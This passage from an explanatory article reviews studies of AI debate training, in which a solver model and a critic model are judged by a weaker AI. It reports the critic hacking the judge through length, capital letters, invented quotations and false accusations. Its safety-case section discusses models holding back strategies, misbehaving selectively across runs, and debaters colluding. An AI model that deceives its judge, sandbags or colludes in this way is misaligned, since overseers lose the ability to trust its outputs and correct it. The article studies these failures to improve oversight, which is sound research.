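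of that gap. This percentage is sensitive to small changes because the gap is narrow. The answer-checker figure comes from a single training run, and if it had been one point lower, the share would have been about 57%. The team's calculation gives debate a 99.87% chance of having the higher peak, but the researchers say this is overconfident, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

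The team considers the steady accuracy more important than the higher peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it needs a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if training continues too long. But the debate runs also trained more slowly. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could delay hacking too, so a baseline with the same reduced rate would help separate the effect of debate from the effect of slower learning.

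Two other attempts to make the judge's task easier did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge chose between two solutions, but Alice learned to hack the judge even faster. In the other, Alice had to write short numbered steps, which were easier to inspect, but her accuracy peaked lower and fell rapidly.

### Why the critic had to be brief

Bob also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long texts. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob always wins, Alice gets the same reward for a correct answer as for a wrong one, so she has nothing to learn from. The team therefore penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits gave similar results.

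Bob still tried to win by style, using bold type and capital letters and insisting that Alice's solution had a catastrophic flaw. Some of his critiques identified steps she had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem. His usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely did, because he received more reward when Alice lost.

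One simple rule stopped the collapse, which supports the view that good rules can replace a judge's knowledge. The judge learned no mathematics, and enforcing the rule required none. But the team needed the rule, which kept Bob brief, because the judge couldn't reliably tell a strong objection from a long one. A judge who understood the subject could have benefited from a longer explanation. The limit may also prevent Bob from explaining subtle errors, which are the ones a less capable judge most needs explained. The researchers think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

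Another experiment gives the sceptics stronger support. The team kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the true answers. When he was rewarded for classifying her solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When he was rewarded for convincing the weaker judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or its verdict may be too hard to change.

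Another difficulty is that the judge has to say whether Alice's final answer is correct, and a solution with a bad step can still end in the right answer. So even after accepting Bob's objection, the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

### A weaker judge and one more turn

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. They compared Alice alone, Alice followed by Bob, and a version in which Alice also replied to Bob. With the weakened judge, each additional turn made the MCC more stable and improved accuracy, whereas the normal judge had gained nothing from the extra reply. Alice's accuracy in the longest version nearly matched the result with the normal judge and a single critique.

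This supports the idea that more debate can make up for a weaker judge, at least over a moderate range. But the weakened judge had less time to think, while its trained weights, and therefore its knowledge of mathematics, stayed the same. This makes it more like a hurried reviewer than like the manager who has never studied statistics.

The arguments did not become more honest. In the two-turn version, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, she used capital letters and accusations too, but her reply still seemed to turn the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

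### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts these results with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose in all their runs. With the weaker of two judges, it rose more with a critic than without one, but less than when the solver was rewarded using the true answers. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In a longer version of the debate, the critic would first say the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

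The solver can keep improving under such a judge because training compares its answers with one another. Suppose that after the critic's attacks, the judge approves 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the solver's answers to a question are correct, the average reward is 12.5%. Correct answers still score 7.5 percentage points above average and wrong ones 7.5 below, so training makes correct answers more likely. But the critic may eventually win every time, which would remove this difference, as happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

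Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question without training any models. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair of solution and critique. The group then calculated which solution would win if the solver could choose the best of up to 20 solutions and the critic could choose the most damaging of up to 10 critiques. This procedure, best-of-N selection, imitates some of the pressure that training puts on a judge.

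| | Debaters | Main judge | Tasks | Limit on each critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Hard mathematics | 50 to 150 words |
| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics the model had largely mastered | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.6-35B | Programs, puzzles and formal proofs | One to three paragraphs |

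On the programming problems, solutions chosen by the judge's score alone were more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. But a critic that chose its most damaging critique was no more useful, within the margin of error, than one that didn't choose. A rebuttal helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

One programming example shows that a winning critique may have little to do with the truth. The program had to calculate how many random moves a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a network. The critic tested it on a network made up of a centre point and two neighbours. The critic said that the answer was 4 and the program gave 6, and the judge's estimated probability that the program was right fell to zero.

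The program was wrong, but the right answer is 5. The first move reaches one neighbour and the second returns to the centre. If *E* is the average number of moves from the centre to the other neighbour, then *E* = 1 + ½(1 + *E*), because half the time the walker goes the wrong way and has to come back. This gives *E* = 3 and a total of 5. A weaker critique of the same program had miscalculated the answer as 6 and concluded that the program passed this test, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A confidently stated number changed the verdict, and the new verdict happened to be correct.

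*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends that developers reward critics for checks that could prove an answer wrong, such as small counterexamples, rather than for general disagreement. The example shows that the judge, or a program, would still have to run the check.

### Why the studies differ

The DeepMind team attributes much of the difference from Wells and colleagues' results to the task. Their own model still had a lot to learn about solving the problems and criticising solutions. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and the DeepMind team thinks this is why they restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain in accuracy could therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. Their results also come from one set of runs with a single random seed, and they had put more effort into the instructions for debate than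 into those for the solver working alone.

The rules also differed. The DeepMind critic could use fewer words, and in the longest version Alice spoke last, whereas Wells and colleagues' critic always spoke last. These differences fit the idea that a critic with more freedom will use it to exploit the judge, although no experiment has changed only the critic's freedom between the two set-ups.

The results conflict more sharply on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that a critic that simply followed instructions was usually enough. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, Alice did no better than the baseline when the critic did not learn. One possible reason is that best-of-N selection chooses only among answers a model already gives to one question, while reinforcement learning can develop a habit that beats a fixed critic on every question. A critic that is also learning can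 adapt to that habit. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such general tricks. It also used only 28 questions in its main analysis, debaters without private reasoning and a judge that answered in a single word.

Carro and colleagues conclude from this work that debate is promising for training, but that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge remains an open challenge. The problem may also extend beyond debate. In their introduction to Paul Christiano's 2026 lectures on AI risk, Christiano and Wiblin say that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A rule against posing as the judge would stop Alice's most obvious trick, but training would still reward any trick the rule didn't cover.

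### What a safety case would require

Suppose a developer had a debate protocol that no longer led to judge hacking. It would still have to show that the resulting system was safe to use. Buhl and three co-authors sketched such an argument, known as a safety case, in 2025. Their example is an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre. It works for about 12 hours on a task that would take people one or two weeks and sends back a paper, and then the developer resets the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

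1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because debates and retraining continue.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The theorems about debate mostly concern the second claim. They describe what the best players would do, but a developer has to find such players by training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. Even if a judge can certify answers to every problem in PSPACE, training may still fail to produce a system that finds those answers.

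The developer also needs exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the system is not holding back its best strategies (exploration hacking). If Bob never uses an objection that would expose a whole class of false studies, the rewards will still level off as if both players had reached their best. The DeepMind team compared versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training and found that their win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of the steps. This suggests that neither player was still improving much, but the win rates could be just as stable if the players were holding back.

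UK AISI, where Buhl and her co-authors worked, lists several possible tests for whether a model is holding back. One is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. The evidence is weaker if Bob has the same reason to hold back, as he might if he and Alice are the same model. Another test estimates how well the system should be able to do by taking the best of many answers from a trusted model. UK AISI doesn't yet know how to reliably guarantee that a model isn't holding back, and expects to need new methods for examining the model's internals.

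The DeepMind experiments included a mild version of this problem. The team told Alice, a model, to give wrong final answers, and at first it did. Through training for reward, it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Ignoring an instruction is probably much easier to learn than giving up a goal acquired in earlier training. The researchers left testing the second case for later.

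The second claim requires both good human input and a sound protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments. In the sketch, a model imitates human judges because people could not judge enough debates themselves. The developer must therefore limit two kinds of systematic error: people's mistakes about the world and the model's mistakes about what people would say. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure. It also warns that a debater could change a term's definition between sub-claims. A judge who sees only one leaf claim would not notice the change, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to reveal it.

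The fourth claim depends on how errors are spread across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But an agent that chose when to misbehave could make no errors in two runs and 30 in the third, and its average would still be 1%. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors within each run as well as a low average. The sketch also has another version of the model debate the finished paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

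Debate also fails as a check if the two sides cooperate. The DeepMind team assumes that the models do not collude when training starts and that competition will keep them from learning to. Buhl and her colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch, which excludes questions that involve value judgements.

### Why mathematics may be an easier case

The judge in the DeepMind experiment was more capable than the comparison with human overseers might suggest. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and Alice's peak accuracy with debate was only eight points higher. On many problems, the judge could check her answer by working out its own, which the hospital manager can't do with a regression.

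A mathematics problem also has one right answer, which limits how far a persuasive argument can mislead a careful judge. When the question is whether a summary is fair or a research plan is promising, the judge may have no calculation to check. The DeepMind researchers expect that an AI judge will find it much harder in such cases to tell sound reasoning from flattery or merely plausible arguments.

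Debate training never used the answer key for rewards, but the key let the researchers see that accuracy collapsed when Bob wrote long critiques, so they knew to limit him. Without it, they would have seen Bob winning most debates, which could also mean that he was finding real mistakes, and they could not have calculated the MCC. For tasks that have no answer key, they plan to use a stronger AI model, kept out of training, in its place. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not those that fool both.

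The DeepMind team expects AI models to do the judging in this kind of training, because one attempt at a task may be millions of tokens long. People would design the rules and audit the results. In the hospital example, the developer could create artificial patient records with a known effect of home visits, train systems to debate studies of those records, and adjust the rules until the judge's verdicts were accurate. The 150-word limit would leave Bob enough room to say that 130 patients were missing from the analysis. He might need more words to explain why the missing patients mattered, and the developer would have to find out whether a judge could follow that explanation without also believing a false one of the same length.
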